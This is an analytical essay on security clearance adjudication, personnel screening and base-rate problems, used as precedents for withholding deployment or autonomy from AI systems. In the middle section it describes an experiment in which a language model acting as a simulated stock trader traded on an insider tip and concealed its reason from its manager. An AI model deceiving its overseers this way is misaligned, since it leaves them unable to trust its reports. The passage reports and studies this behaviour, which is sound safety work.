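# Security Clearances and Personnel Screening as Precedents for Withholding Deployment or Autonomy from AI Systems

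## What does it mean to refuse a role because of predicted behavior?

Governments and employers deny some people access to jobs, secrets and facilities because of what they might do with it. This differs from disciplining someone for misconduct. Meta was disciplining employees when it dismissed roughly 20 of them in February 2025 for sharing confidential information outside the company, as a spokesperson told Quartz. A US administrative judge was acting on a prediction a year earlier when he or she refused a security clearance to a naturalized citizen whose mother, siblings, aunts and uncles lived in Iran.

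In *ISCR Case No. 22-01203* (2024), a judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals denied a security clearance to a man whom the government had not accused of misconduct. A clearance is an official decision that a person is eligible for access to classified information, and he needed one for a job that a defense contractor had offered him. Iran's Revolutionary Guard had jailed him for playing unapproved religious music in a public square, and had later tortured him. He had renounced his Iranian citizenship, and the judge found that he had nothing but contempt for the regime. The judge denied the clearance because Iran's government could put pressure on him through his family, and its past abuse of the family made that danger more concrete. His mother and sister expected to fly out of Iran within days of the decision, but the judge declined to base the decision on what might happen.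 The judge added that the denial was not a comment on the man's patriotism.

### Punishment, detention and gatekeeping

Predictive gatekeeping means granting or refusing a role, access or release based on how the candidate is expected to behave in it. Punishment, by contrast, responds to a past wrong. Meta's dismissals presuppose that the employees leaked, so an employee who leaked nothing has a complete defense. The applicant with family in Iran had no such defense, because nobody had accused him of anything. Criminal prosecution also depends on what the person did. *Former Army Employee and Top Secret Clearance Holder Arrested and Charged*, an April 2026 Justice Department announcement, reports that a grand jury indicted a woman over an alleged leak to a journalist. To convict her, the department has to prove that she leaked.

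Motives do mix, since a company that fires leakers presumably also wants to prevent future leaks. But punishing someone is sound only if they committed the act, while refusing them a role because of predicted behavior is sound only if there is a sufficient risk of a future act.

The same evidence can be grounds for both punishment and prediction. Thomas Egan worked as a laborer at a Navy facility in Washington State that repairs Trident nuclear submarines. The Navy refused him a clearance because he had been convicted of assault and of possessing a gun as a felon, had left two earlier firearm convictions off his job application, and had spoken of past drinking problems. Egan replied that he had paid his debt to society. That is a strong objection to a second punishment but a much weaker one to a prediction. The Navy was treating his convictions as evidence of how he might act around nuclear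 submarines, and they remained evidence after he had served his sentences.

In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court described a clearance decision as an attempt to predict whether a person might compromise sensitive information, under compulsion or for other reasons, and not as a judgment of his character. The Court added that a refusal may rest on concerns unrelated to conduct, such as close relatives living in a hostile country, which was the applicant's position in the Iranian case 36 years later. Lower courts have extended the idea from employees to job applicants. In *Ronnie Foote v. Steven Chu* (2014), the D.C. Circuit described an earlier ruling in which the judges declined to review the Justice Department's refusal of several applicants, because the refusal rested on the same sort of "predictive judgment".

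Pretrial detention can also rest on a prediction, as when a court holds a defendant because he seems dangerous, but it takes away more than refusing someone a role does. A refused candidate loses one role but keeps the general liberty that a detained person loses, such as choosing where to live, whom to see, and when to leave the building. Losing the role can still be a heavy loss. Every position at Egan's facility was sensitive, so the Navy had no other post there to give him, and he lost his job.

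Gatekeeping can also be partial, which punishment for a proven act mostly does not need to be. While the Navy was still investigating Egan, it based his access on what it knew so far, letting him work on limited duties but keeping him off the submarines.

### The human practices and their AI counterparts

Clearances are the most elaborate of the human practices. Investigators compile a record of the candidate's life, and an official called an adjudicator weighs it and decides eligibility. In the United States, adjudicators work from the 13 headings of the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), issued by the Security Executive Agent, the official in charge of clearance policy across the executive branch. They also apply the whole-person concept, which requires them to consider all available reliable information together, favorable and unfavorable.

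Polygraph screening is often part of the same decision. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent* page lists a separate directive on that use, revised in September 2020. The polygraph records heart rate and other bodily processes as the candidate answers questions, and an examiner infers from the charts whether the answers are truthful. Screening questions have to be general and cover a whole career, because no particular incident is under investigation.

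Integrity tests are cheap questionnaires that employers give to job applicants, often many at a time, to screen some out. OPM's *Integrity/Honesty Tests*, a guide from the US government's personnel office, distinguishes overt tests, which contain direct questions about theft or drug use, from personality-based tests, whose purpose is disguised. Employers use both to predict theft, absenteeism and other harmful conduct at work.

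When the candidate is an AI system, its developer can decline to release it, and a company that has bought access to it can keep it away from certain tools or data. Either can limit its autonomy, meaning the range of actions it may take without a person's approval.

The comparison with human staff comes from personnel security. Paul Martin used to run the UK government's agency for protective security, and Sarah Mercer studies AI agents at the Alan Turing Institute. Their paper *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argues that the definition still works with "entity" in place of "person". Martin and Mercer divide the defenses against insider risk (the risk that someone with authorized access harms the organization, deliberately or not) into measures taken before trust is granted, such as vetting, and measures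 taken afterward, such as monitoring. Predictive gatekeeping covers the first group and any later decision to withdraw access because the forecast of behavior has changed.

An employer verifies an applicant's identity, criminal record, schooling and debts. Martin and Mercer think none of these checks maps directly onto an AI system, but they offer looser analogues. A model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results, serves partly as a CV. An evaluation, a test of a model's abilities or behavior that usually comes before release, replaces part of the vetting. Martin and Mercer also urge "extreme caution" before anyone deploys a fully autonomous system, which amounts to a recommendation to withhold autonomy by default.

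### What a prediction can rest on

These decisions are based on three kinds of evidence: past conduct, test responses, and circumstances unrelated to conduct. The three differ in how they support a forecast and how they can make it wrong.

Predicting behavior from past conduct assumes that people will go on much as before. That assumption is fairly safe when the past act resembles the feared one, as when an official who has mishandled secret papers asks for access to more of them. It is less safe when the acts differ. For example, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a committee of scientists, raises the question of whether past use of illegal drugs, or lying about it, predicts future spying. Martin points out in *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover*, a commentary for the British defense institute RUSI, that a clean record in official files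 does not prove past good behavior, let alone future trustworthiness. He also complains that some published lists of warning signs look like little more than guesswork.

For an AI system, this kind of evidence would be a record of how it has behaved in real use. Martin and Mercer wrote in 2025 that models had no equivalent of a criminal record, but that a body such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep one, and that a model's reputation among its users already gave a rough indication of its behavior.

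Test responses, such as polygraph charts, questionnaire answers and evaluation results, exist because the gatekeeper asked for them. The gatekeeper can ask every candidate the same questions, including candidates with no history, but candidates may know what is at stake and answer accordingly. The right answer on overt integrity tests is often obvious, so OPM advises caution with the scores.

Some AI evaluations seem to fall between a test and a record of conduct. Martin and Mercer describe an experiment in which researchers gave a language model a simulated job as a stock trader, together with an inside tip. The model traded on the tip, although it had information that the company disapproved of insider trading, and then hid the real reason from its manager. This is stronger evidence than a professed attitude, because the model carried out the trade and wrote the misleading report. But the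 market was simulated, nobody was harmed, and the researchers had built the setting to learn about other settings. The behavior still belongs with test responses, because someone has to argue that it carries over to a real firm, and that argument is open to dispute. Martin and Mercer suggest that the model may have missed an implication obvious to most people, that an employee should do what management wants, and so may not have intended to deceive anyone.

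If Egan deliberately left the convictions off his job application, he misled a real employer about a real job, though he said he thought the form did not ask about convictions more than seven years old. Lying to a vetting officer is misconduct in itself, and the Security Executive Agent also treats deliberate falsification as a possible sign of how a person will protect secrets. A model's conduct inside a simulation is misconduct in itself only if the model also acts on something outside the simulation.

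Circumstances unrelated to conduct include foreign relatives and, in some cases, debts that somebody else could exploit. The forecast in these cases is mainly about outside pressure. The judge in the Iranian case accepted that the applicant had loyalties in the United States, but doubted that they would outweigh his bonds with his family if someone forced him to choose. Such evidence is uncomfortable because an applicant cannot remove it by behaving well. This applicant had not seen his relatives in Iran for about 14 years and rarely contacted them, but the judge took even that as a sign of affection, because the applicant had kept his distance out of fear for their safety.

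Martin and Mercer's nearest AI analogues are the place where developers built the system, which they compare to nationality, and its training data, which they compare to a person's associations. The second comparison seems weaker. An applicant's relatives may never influence anything he does at work, whereas training data shapes a model's behavior directly. Suspect data is therefore closer to a possible cause of misbehavior than to a source of outside pressure.

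### Counting the errors

Whatever evidence it uses, a screen sorts candidates into those it flags and those it passes, and it can be wrong about people in either group. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for sensitive posts, that 10 of them would go on to betray the organization, and that the screen flags 80 percent of those 10 and, by mistake, 10 percent of everyone else. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any screen.

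| | Real threats | Trustworthy candidates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Passed | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the screened group that is, or will become, a threat, which here is 10 in 1,000, or 1 percent. The 99 trustworthy people the screen flags are false positives, and the 2 threats it passes are false negatives. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged candidates who are threats, which is 8 out of 107, or about 7.5 percent. A manager who refuses everyone the screen flags will be wrong about more than nine in ten of them, even though the screen catches 8 of the 10 threats and clears 90 percent of the trustworthy people.

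The reason is the size of the two groups. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of threats that the screen flags and *f* the share of trustworthy candidates that it flags, then

positive predictive value = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. The same screen flags 400 threats and 50 trustworthy people in a group where half the candidates are threats, which gives a positive predictive value of 89 percent. The National Research Council reached the same result by counting false positives for each threat caught. That number is about 1,000 times higher when one person in 1,000 is a threat than when one in two is. The committee found that the base rate matters far more than the accuracy of the test or the strictness of the cut-off.

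Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A more lenient rule might flag only 10 of the trustworthy candidates but catch only 3 of the 10 threats. Only a more accurate screen reduces both errors. The American rule that officials resolve any doubt in favor of national security amounts to a strict cut-off, with more false positives in exchange for fewer false negatives.

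Real gatekeepers cannot fill in such a table. The National Research Council notes that nobody knows the base rate in a screening program, and that it depends on what counts as a threat, since careless talk about secrets at home is probably far more common than espionage. Gatekeepers also cannot count the false positives. A spy who passes may later be discovered, but a refused applicant, such as the man with relatives in Iran, never gets the access that would have shown whether the forecast was right.

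Research on integrity tests more often reports a validity coefficient, the correlation between a test score and the later behavior it is meant to predict. A coefficient of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Because the coefficient summarizes the whole range of scores, an employer also needs the cut-off score and the base rate of the behavior to work out how many honest applicants the test will turn away.

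## How does a security clearance decision work?

On September 25, 2024, an applicant not named in the public record filled in an electronic questionnaire for a US security clearance. An administrative judge granted the clearance more than 20 months later, on June 12, 2026. The judge found that the applicant had mitigated the government's concerns about his or her finances, meaning that there was enough reason to set them aside (Harvey, 2026, *ISCR Case No. 25-01124*). Most applicants never come before a judge, but the cases that do start in the same way as the others and leave a public record.

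### From questionnaire to decision

The questionnaire, Standard Form 86, covers the applicant's homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and trouble with the police. OPM tells applicants on the form that answering is voluntary, but that officials cannot finish the investigation unless they answer every item. It adds that officials will consider how recent, serious and relevant to the job the information is, and whether it fits with everything else they know. Applicants who give false answers can lose the clearance or the job, and can be prosecuted.

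Investigators then check the answers. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by Congress's investigative office, reports that more than 100 departments and agencies take part in the clearance process, but the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95 percent of background investigations. Applicants must cooperate, which can mean sitting for an interview, a psychological evaluation or a polygraph. Refusing without good reason normally leads to denial. DCSA has begun to use software for some of the checking. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who wants AI to make "little tiny decisions" and pass them up to a human.

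An adjudicator reads the resulting file and decides. DCSA makes 85 percent of the government's clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting (PV)* (2025). If the adjudicator is satisfied, the case ends there. Top Secret cases took 227 days and Secret cases 156 in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), but those figures cover only the fastest 90 percent of contractor cases. GAO found that DCSA miscalculated its averages from 2020 to 2024, which made the process look faster than it was.

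If the adjudicator is not satisfied, a contractor's employee receives a statement of reasons. Harvey's applicant got one on September 23, 2025, almost a year after filling in the questionnaire. The standard wording is cautious. In a case that another administrative judge decided in June (Cefola, 2026), the Defense Department had written that its adjudicators could not make the "preliminary affirmative finding" that a clearance was clearly consistent with the national interest. Officials only have to state why they are not yet satisfied, without alleging that the applicant will leak anything. The applicant can answer in writing and ask for a hearing.

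A person who gets a clearance stays under continuous vetting, and contractors' staff must also update their questionnaires every five years (Smith, 2026, *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors*).

### The 13 guidelines

Adjudicators and judges both apply Security Executive Agent Directive 4, which the Director of National Intelligence signed as Security Executive Agent in December 2016. It took effect on June 8, 2017, and replaced guidelines from 2005, according to ClearanceJobs' *New Security Clearance Criteria Released* (2017). It still seems to be in force unrevised. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center lists a revision of the polygraph directive but not of this one, and in 2026 a judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals was handling a case under the June 2017 guidelines in which DCSA had issued the statement of reasons on December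 31, 2025.

Each guideline has a paragraph on why the subject matters, followed by a list of conditions that may disqualify an applicant and a list of conditions that may mitigate the concern. The table gives one condition of each kind, shortened.

| Guideline | May disqualify | May mitigate |
|---|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Advocating sabotage or espionage against the country | The person did not know of a group's unlawful aims and left on learning of them |
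| B. Foreign influence | Contact with a relative abroad that creates a heightened risk of pressure | Contact is too casual and infrequent to create much risk |
| C. Foreign preference | Failing to report a foreign passport | Dual citizenship comes only from birth or parentage |
| D. Sexual behavior | Conduct that exposes the person to coercion | The conduct no longer gives anyone leverage |
| E. Personal conduct | Deliberately leaving facts off the questionnaire | The person corrected the omission before anyone raised it |
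| F. Financial considerations | A history of not meeting financial obligations | The person is keeping to a repayment plan |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Drunk driving | The person has completed treatment and changed drinking habits |
| H. Drug involvement and substance misuse | Testing positive for an illegal drug | The person has a record of abstinence and has left drug-using company |
| I. Psychological conditions | Not following a prescribed treatment plan | Treatment controls the condition and the person keeps to it |
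| J. Criminal conduct | A pattern of minor offenses | Evidence of rehabilitation |
| K. Handling protected information | Negligent disclosure | The lapse was inadvertent and isolated, the person reported it promptly, and no secrets got out |
| L. Outside activities | Working for a foreign government | The person quit on learning of the conflict |
| M. Use of information technology | Entering a computer system without permission | The act was unintentional and the person promptly tried to put it right |

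A disqualifying condition does not settle the case, because the adjudicator must also consider whether a mitigating condition resolves the concern. One mitigating condition appears, with small changes of wording, in nine of the 13 guidelines: the behavior happened so long ago, or in such unusual circumstances, that it is unlikely to recur and casts no doubt on the person's current reliability. Applying this condition requires a prediction. If an applicant was arrested for drunk driving six years ago, the adjudicator has to estimate the chance of another arrest, and then judge what the first one suggests about how the applicant would protect classified information.

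### How a debt becomes a forecast

Finances are the most common ground for denial in the only published breakdown. *Security Clearance Denial Rates* (Jones, July 2026), a review of public data written for a job board, reports that officials cited finances in 378 of 486 denials of contractor personnel in 2017, personal conduct in 102, and foreign influence in 33. The sample is narrow because all 486 people had earlier received an interim decision.

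Under Guideline F, the Security Executive Agent treats debt as a warning for two reasons. First, failing to live within one's means may be a sign of weak self-control or unwillingness to follow rules, and a person with those traits might be careless with secrets. Second, the pressure of being badly overextended makes a person more likely to do something illegal for money, and that could be true even of someone with excellent self-control. Unexplained wealth is also a concern because it may be the proceeds of a crime, including espionage.

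Suppose an engineer owes $40,000 on her credit cards because she lost her job while her husband was ill. The guideline allows an adjudicator to excuse debts that arose from events largely beyond her control, as long as she acted responsibly. A layoff and an illness reveal very little about her self-control, so the debt doesn't suggest weak character. But she still owes the money, and a foreign intelligence officer could tempt her by offering to pay it off. To address that concern, she needs to show that the financial pressure is easing, for instance by keeping to a repayment plan. If she had gambled the $40,000 away and left the debt off her questionnaire, there would be concerns about both her self-control and her vulnerability to bribery, and Guideline E would add a third about her honesty.

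Guideline F states these links without any estimate of their strength. A person deep in debt may well be more likely to sell secrets than one who is not, but an adjudicator can't learn from the text whether the risk is twice as high or 50 times as high, or how low it was to start with.

Judges grant clearances in some financial cases and deny them in others. Another applicant filled in the questionnaire about three weeks after Harvey's applicant did, and that case was also decided under Guideline F. Neither applicant had a lawyer. In *ISCR Case No. 25-01156*, Cefola (2026) found that the second applicant had not mitigated the concern, and denied the clearance. The different outcomes do not prove that the judges disagree, because a decision under Guideline F depends so much on why a debt arose and what the debtor has done about it.

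### A case with no misconduct

Guideline B, on foreign influence, can count against an applicant who has done nothing wrong. The refusal of the applicant with relatives in Iran shows how adjudicators apply it from start to finish.

The concern was his mother and siblings, who lived abroad. Under the Security Executive Agent's guidelines, any contact with a relative abroad may disqualify an applicant if it creates a heightened risk of pressure or coercion. Adjudicators should also consider the country, including whether it is known for targeting Americans to get classified information. His family would have been a much smaller problem if they had lived in Norway.

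Three mitigating conditions might have helped him. The first applies when an applicant is unlikely to have to choose between his relatives and the United States. That was hard to argue given how Iran's government had already treated the family. The second applies when an applicant's ties to the United States are so deep that officials can expect him to side with it, and the judge doubted that his were deep enough. The third covers contact so casual and infrequent that it creates little risk. His contact was infrequent, but the judge did not consider it casual. Because none of the conditions resolved the concern, the judge refused the clearance.

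An applicant in debt can address most of the concerns under Guideline F by filing his tax returns, seeing a credit counselor and starting to pay what he owes. He can do much less about concerns under Guideline B. Reporting foreign contacts promptly counts in his favor, but a hostile government could still pressure him through his mother if she lives within its reach.

### The whole person and the benefit of the doubt

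Adjudicators are supposed to set whatever they find under a guideline against the rest of the person's life. For conduct, DCSA's *The Adjudicative Process* lists the nine factors from Directive 4:

- the nature, extent and seriousness of the conduct
- the circumstances, including whether the person knew what he or she was taking part in
- how often it happened and how recently
- the person's age and maturity at the time
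- how far participation was voluntary
- rehabilitation and other permanent changes in behavior
- the motive
- the potential for pressure, coercion, exploitation or duress
- the likelihood that the conduct will continue or recur

A judge sentencing someone would ask many of the same questions about age, motive and seriousness to help decide how much blame the person deserves, but a clearance decision uses the answers as evidence for the last item, the likelihood that the conduct will recur. For example, a theft at 17 under the influence of older friends is a poor guide to what a 40-year-old will do.

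Weighing everything together can also hurt an applicant. Several problems, each too minor to justify a refusal under its own guideline, can justify one if together they suggest poor judgment. A single problem can also be enough. An agency may even stop investigating once it has reliable and serious disqualifying information, without going on to collect the favorable information.

Officials must also resolve any doubt in favor of national security. In practice they must tolerate some doubt, because they clear most people and no file removes all doubt about what a person will do over the next 20 years. The Security Executive Agent seems to accept this, since the directive describes the aim of adjudication as deciding whether someone is "an acceptable security risk". The rule matters most in close cases. An adjudicator who cannot decide about an applicant should refuse clearance, while an ordinary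 employer might take a chance.

Instead of refusing a clearance, an adjudicator can approve the applicant with a warning that further incidents may lead to revocation, or recommend an exception when specific measures can manage the risk. According to Jones, DCSA offers the second kind of approval, which it calls conditional eligibility, only under the five guidelines on sexual behavior, finances, alcohol, drugs and crime, and not under the guideline on foreign influence.

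### How many people hold clearances, and how many are refused

On October 1, 2019, 4,243,937 people were eligible for access to classified information and 2,949,756 of them had it, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). For October 2022, Jones cites a Government Accountability Office figure of about 5.4 million. The two figures come from different counts, so the difference need not mean rapid growth. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency completed about 722,800 adjudications in fiscal 2025 and had about 4.18 million people under continuous vetting.

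Refusals are much harder to count. ODNI blacked out the denial rates in its 2019 report, and Jones found no later public edition. ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance Denials and Revocations Down in 2020-21* (2021) gives figures from a records request for the Defense Department, which accounts for most clearance holders. The department denied or revoked an average of about 5,657 clearances a year from fiscal 2016 to fiscal 2019. For fiscal 2021, Jones found an official total of 1,810 denials and revocations in 836,461 closed cases, or 0.22 percent.

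The 0.22 percent figure differs from an applicant's chance of refusal because the 1,810 include people who lost clearances they already held, and the 836,461 include decisions about general fitness for federal jobs and about identity badges. The figure also misses some of the people the system keeps out, since some with bad records presumably never apply and others withdraw once they see the questions.

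The official statistics are also unreliable. GAO checked 305 figures that seven agencies reported for one quarter of 2024 and found 191 inaccurate or incomplete. The seven were not a representative sample, but they report on more than 90 percent of clearance holders. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, for example, reported 839 Top Secret adjudications for contractors, but its own case files showed 142.

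### Why the guidelines contain no number

No guideline sets an amount of debt, or a number of years since the last drug use, that decides a case. The Security Executive Agent instead calls for "an overall common sense judgment" on the merits of each case. This makes sense because any limit on the amount of debt would treat the two versions of the $40,000 debt alike. The closest thing to a fixed bar is the Bond Amendment, a set of statutory restrictions related to drug use, psychological conditions and crime. Agencies can waive some of these restrictions in deserving cases, but they cannot clear anyone who is currently using drugs illegally.

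Two other reasons seem likely, although the guidelines mention neither. To set a defensible limit, officials would need to know how the risk of betrayal rises with debt, and there are too few known traitors to work that out. If the limit were published, applicants would also know exactly how much debt to stay under.

Britain also relies on judgment. Its main levels of vetting are the Counter-Terrorist Check, for people who work close to public figures or at likely targets; the Security Check, for regular access to secret material; and Developed Vetting, for regular, unsupervised access to top secret material. Developed Vetting resembles the American process, with a long questionnaire, checks of police, credit and security-service records, and a searching interview about the candidate's private life and money. Candidates normally need about ten years' residence in the country, a requirement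 meant to give officials a record to examine rather than to measure how risky the candidate is.

This much discretion makes decisions less consistent. The doubt rule requires adjudicators to set a strict cut-off but does not specify where. Two adjudicators can read the same file in good faith and disagree, and nothing in the text shows which of them is wrong. Applicants cannot work out beforehand whether their debts are too large, and an auditor cannot easily tell a harsh adjudicator from one who had harder cases.

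Researchers could measure the problem directly by giving the same files to several adjudicators and counting how often they agree. Comparing agencies is a much weaker test, but the differences are large. According to Jones, in fiscal 2015 the CIA denied 8.5 percent of initial cases, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency 7.0 percent and the National Security Agency 6.1 percent, while the FBI and the State Department each denied 0.1 percent and the Defense Intelligence Agency's rate rounded to zero. These rates predate the 2017 guidelines, and the agencies did not all count in the same way. The FBI and the State Department could drop unsuitable candidates before the clearance stage without recording a denial, which may explain their low rates. It does not explain the gap between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which are both part of the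 Defense Department.

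## Whom do clearances miss, and whom do they wrongly exclude?

The CIA refused far more applicants in 2015 than the FBI did, but the two rates do not show which agency judged its applicants more accurately. That depends on how many people each agency cleared who later betrayed secrets, and how many it refused who would have done so. Researchers know something about cleared people who became spies, because investigators catch some of them, but almost nothing about trustworthy people whom agencies turned away.

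### The Americans who spied

The Defense Department founded the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center in 1986, after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had sold codes to the Soviet Union for years. Its researchers use press reports, books and other open sources to keep a database of Americans who spied or tried to. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, sorted the 209 people in it by when they began. Most were convicted, but she also counted some who defected or died before trial.

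| Began spying | Held a clearance | Held none | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 51 | 12 | 5 | 68 |
| 1980–1989 | 50 | 21 | 3 | 74 |
| 1990–2015 | 37 | 29 | 1 | 67 |
| Total | 138 | 62 | 9 | 209 |

About two-thirds of the known spies held a clearance when they began spying. Twelve of the 62 who didn't had lost their access earlier, and relied on memory or on documents they had kept.

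Vetting officers could have done little about most of the other 50. Twenty-one worked with an accomplice who had access, and 16 passed only unclassified information. The growing share of spies without clearances also partly reflects what prosecutors pursue and what Herbig counts, since her later cases include more export law violations and unregistered foreign agents. In one of these later cases, Marc Knapp, an unemployed collector of military hardware with no clearance, offered a fighter jet for $3.25 million to an undercover agent posing as a buyer for Iran.

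Known espionage by cleared people is extremely rare. The 37 who began spying between 1990 and 2015 average about 1.4 a year. The Defense Department alone had 2.1 million cleared people in 2000, so the known rate was below one in a million a year. If nine out of ten spies escaped notice, the true rate would still be below one in 100,000.

Such a low base rate makes it hard to learn much from the spies' warning signs. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), an earlier study of 150 people in the same database, found that 80 percent had shown at least one behavior or condition that the guidelines count against an applicant. Debts had made 39 percent willing to sell secrets, 27 percent drank too much, and 27 percent used illegal drugs. The true figures may be higher, because the researchers had to record a behavior or condition as absent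 if the press had not reported it.

This evidence for the guidelines has no comparison group. Herbig and Wiskoff concede that they cannot tell how common the same problems were among cleared people who never spied. If one cleared person in ten had such a problem (an invented figure), 210,000 people in a cleared population of 2.1 million would have one. At the known rate, about 14 of the 2.1 million would begin spying over ten years, and about 11 of those 14 would have had such a problem. There would then be roughly 19,000 people with a problem for every known spy among them.

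John Walker, a Navy sailor who sold secrets to the Soviet Union, had been convicted of burglary in his youth. Herbig and Wiskoff write that these convictions accurately predicted his attitude to other people's property, but the link is easier to see in hindsight. They also write that when he enlisted, it was not unusual for teenage delinquents to choose between the military and jail. A rule that excluded Walker would also have excluded many young sailors who never became spies.

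### When do people turn?

Martin and Mercer claim that most known insiders become active only after joining an organization, and that infiltration by people who already have hostile intentions is less common. Their claim covers fraud, leaking and sabotage as well as espionage. If they are right, even a perfect investigation on the day of application would miss most future offenders, because they would not yet have any bad intentions to find.

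Herbig and Wiskoff reach the same conclusion about spies, writing that very few people apply for access to classified information intending to commit espionage. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer at the defense contractor Northrop, is a typical case, and a check meant to reduce the risk of betrayal helped push him into it. His marriage had failed, his debts were mounting, and his clearance was due for its five-year reinvestigation. He feared that investigators would find the debts and that he would lose his clearance and then his job, so in 1984 he offered documents on stealth technology to the Soviets. The FBI intercepted him, and he received two life sentences.

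In the months before their first attempt, 41 of the 150 spies had gone through a personal upheaval, such as a divorce, a death or a new love affair. This is weak evidence that people turn to spying after they are hired, since Herbig and Wiskoff note that most people have ups and downs over any eight months. Richards Heuer, a Defense Department security researcher, reports that about 75 percent of the cleared Americans arrested for espionage over a 20-year period had either approached a foreign intelligence service themselves or joined a friend who had. That suggests foreign governments had recruited and planted few of them, although a volunteer may also have decided to spy before applying.

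Some spies were planted, and they did great damage. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez, a graduate student, in 1983. She recruited a fellow student, Ana Montes, and the two went to Cuba in 1985 for training that included practice polygraphs. Montes became the top intelligence official on Cuba at the Defense Intelligence Agency and reported to Havana for 17 years. Walter Kendall Myers was already a Cuban agent when he took a State Department job that gave him access to secrets, and he and his wife spied for three decades. James Clark had been spying for ten years when he applied for a clearance in 1986. He received it after lying on the application about his involvement with radical and Communist groups.

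These cases show a weakness in any count of known insiders. Martin and Mercer warn that the most capable insiders may never be discovered, and a recruit whom a foreign service has trained in advance is probably harder to catch than an engineer who panics over his debts. If there were 40 planted agents and 40 employees who turned after joining, and investigators caught 4 of the planted agents and 20 of the others, then 83 percent of the known insiders would have turned after joining, although the true share is half. Of the 150 spies that Herbig and Wiskoff studied, 39 were intercepted before they had passed anything, so the database does include many incompetent ones.

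The claim therefore holds for known cases, and probably for ordinary theft and leaking by disgruntled staff. It is less certain for agents of a patient foreign government, whom initial vetting is best able to stop.

### What happens to the people who are refused?

Nobody has a database of wrongly refused applicants, because a refused applicant never gets the access that would test the prediction about them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The "labels" are the outcomes needed to check a prediction, and the decision itself determines which ones researchers can observe. A bank has the same problem with loans, because it learns who defaults only among the people it lent to.

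This can make a useless rule look accurate. Suppose an agency has 1,000 applicants, 10 of whom would betray it, and refuses 200 because of their handwriting. Handwriting has nothing to do with loyalty, so on average the agency turns away 2 of the threats and 198 trustworthy people. Of the 800 it clears, 792 stay loyal. The agency can truthfully report that 99 percent of the people it cleared stayed loyal, but the figure would have been the same if it had cleared everyone.

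A harmful rule could look almost as good. If all 200 refused applicants were trustworthy, the agency would have cleared all 10 threats, and 98.75 percent of its staff would still be loyal. If investigators later caught only 2 of those 10, the other 8 would count as loyal, and 99.75 percent of the staff would appear to be. The agency would find no evidence against the director's claim in the files on the 200 refused applicants, because those people never had access.

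Clearing some of the people who would be refused under the rule, and watching what they do, would reveal very little about espionage, even if an agency agreed to it. If the government cleared 10,000 borderline applicants and followed them for ten years, it could expect 0.1 spies among them at a rate of one in a million a year. If they were 20 times as likely to spy as other people, it could expect two, and even that number might be due to chance.

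Researchers could instead compare strict and lenient adjudicators who receive similar files. If the people whom only the lenient adjudicators would clear caused no more trouble than anyone else, the strict ones were refusing too many. The comparison would have to use common failings, such as mishandled documents. Applying the result to espionage would then require showing that people who are careless with documents are also the ones likely to sell them. That is not obvious, since a careful ideologue like Myers might never break a minor rule.

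Official denials also undercount the people the process keeps out, because an applicant who waits a year and then takes another job is not recorded as a denial. Published processing times omitted the longest waits too. Government Executive's *Is the Security Clearance Process Keeping Diverse Candidates from Fed Jobs?* (2022) reported that they left out the slowest 10 percent of applicants, and that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence was reviewing those delays.

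### Gay applicants

The same lack of outcomes makes it hard to test a rule against a whole group. For decades the US government treated homosexuality as a security risk, on the theory that foreign agents could blackmail gay employees. In *High Tech Gays v. Defense Industrial Security Clearance Office* (1990), gay applicants challenged the Defense Department's practice of investigating them longer and more intrusively than other people. A federal appeals court upheld the practice. The judges asked only whether it had a rational basis, and they accepted the argument that Soviet intelligence singled out gay people, so the department did not have to prove that gay employees gave in to pressure more often than others.

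In 1995, President Clinton issued an executive order that barred agencies from drawing an adverse inference from sexual orientation alone. Under the present guidelines, sexual behavior is a concern if it exposes a person to coercion or shows poor judgment.

Herbig could establish the sexual orientation of 173 of the 209 spies, and 7 of those, or 4 percent, were gay. That is a lower share than one would expect if gay people were an exceptional danger. But it doesn't refute the old policy of excluding them, because the policy kept some gay people away from secrets, and others presumably hid their orientation from investigators and reporters. A defender could say that the number was low because the exclusion worked, but he could have said the same about any group the government excluded, including one that posed no danger.

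One of the seven was probably Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force sergeant in Berlin with access to highly classified material. He realized he was gay while serving among people he knew to be hostile to homosexuality, and he did not dare talk about it. According to Herbig and Wiskoff, he asked his supervisors to take away his clearance, but they sent him to a psychiatrist instead because he would have been hard to replace. In 1983 he began crossing the Berlin Wall to meet East German agents, who were careful to show him acceptance, and he gave them secrets for years. The case seems better evidence that fear of exposure made him vulnerable than that being gay did, and the Air Force's attitude was a large part of what he feared.

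### Applicants with foreign ties

Foreign ties still count against applicants, and there is more evidence for this concern. Of the 150 spies in the 2002 study, 66 had what Herbig and Wiskoff call foreign attachments, such as relatives abroad, close or professional ties to foreigners, or business interests overseas. Foreign intelligence services had recruited two-fifths of these 66, but only 6 percent of the spies without such attachments.

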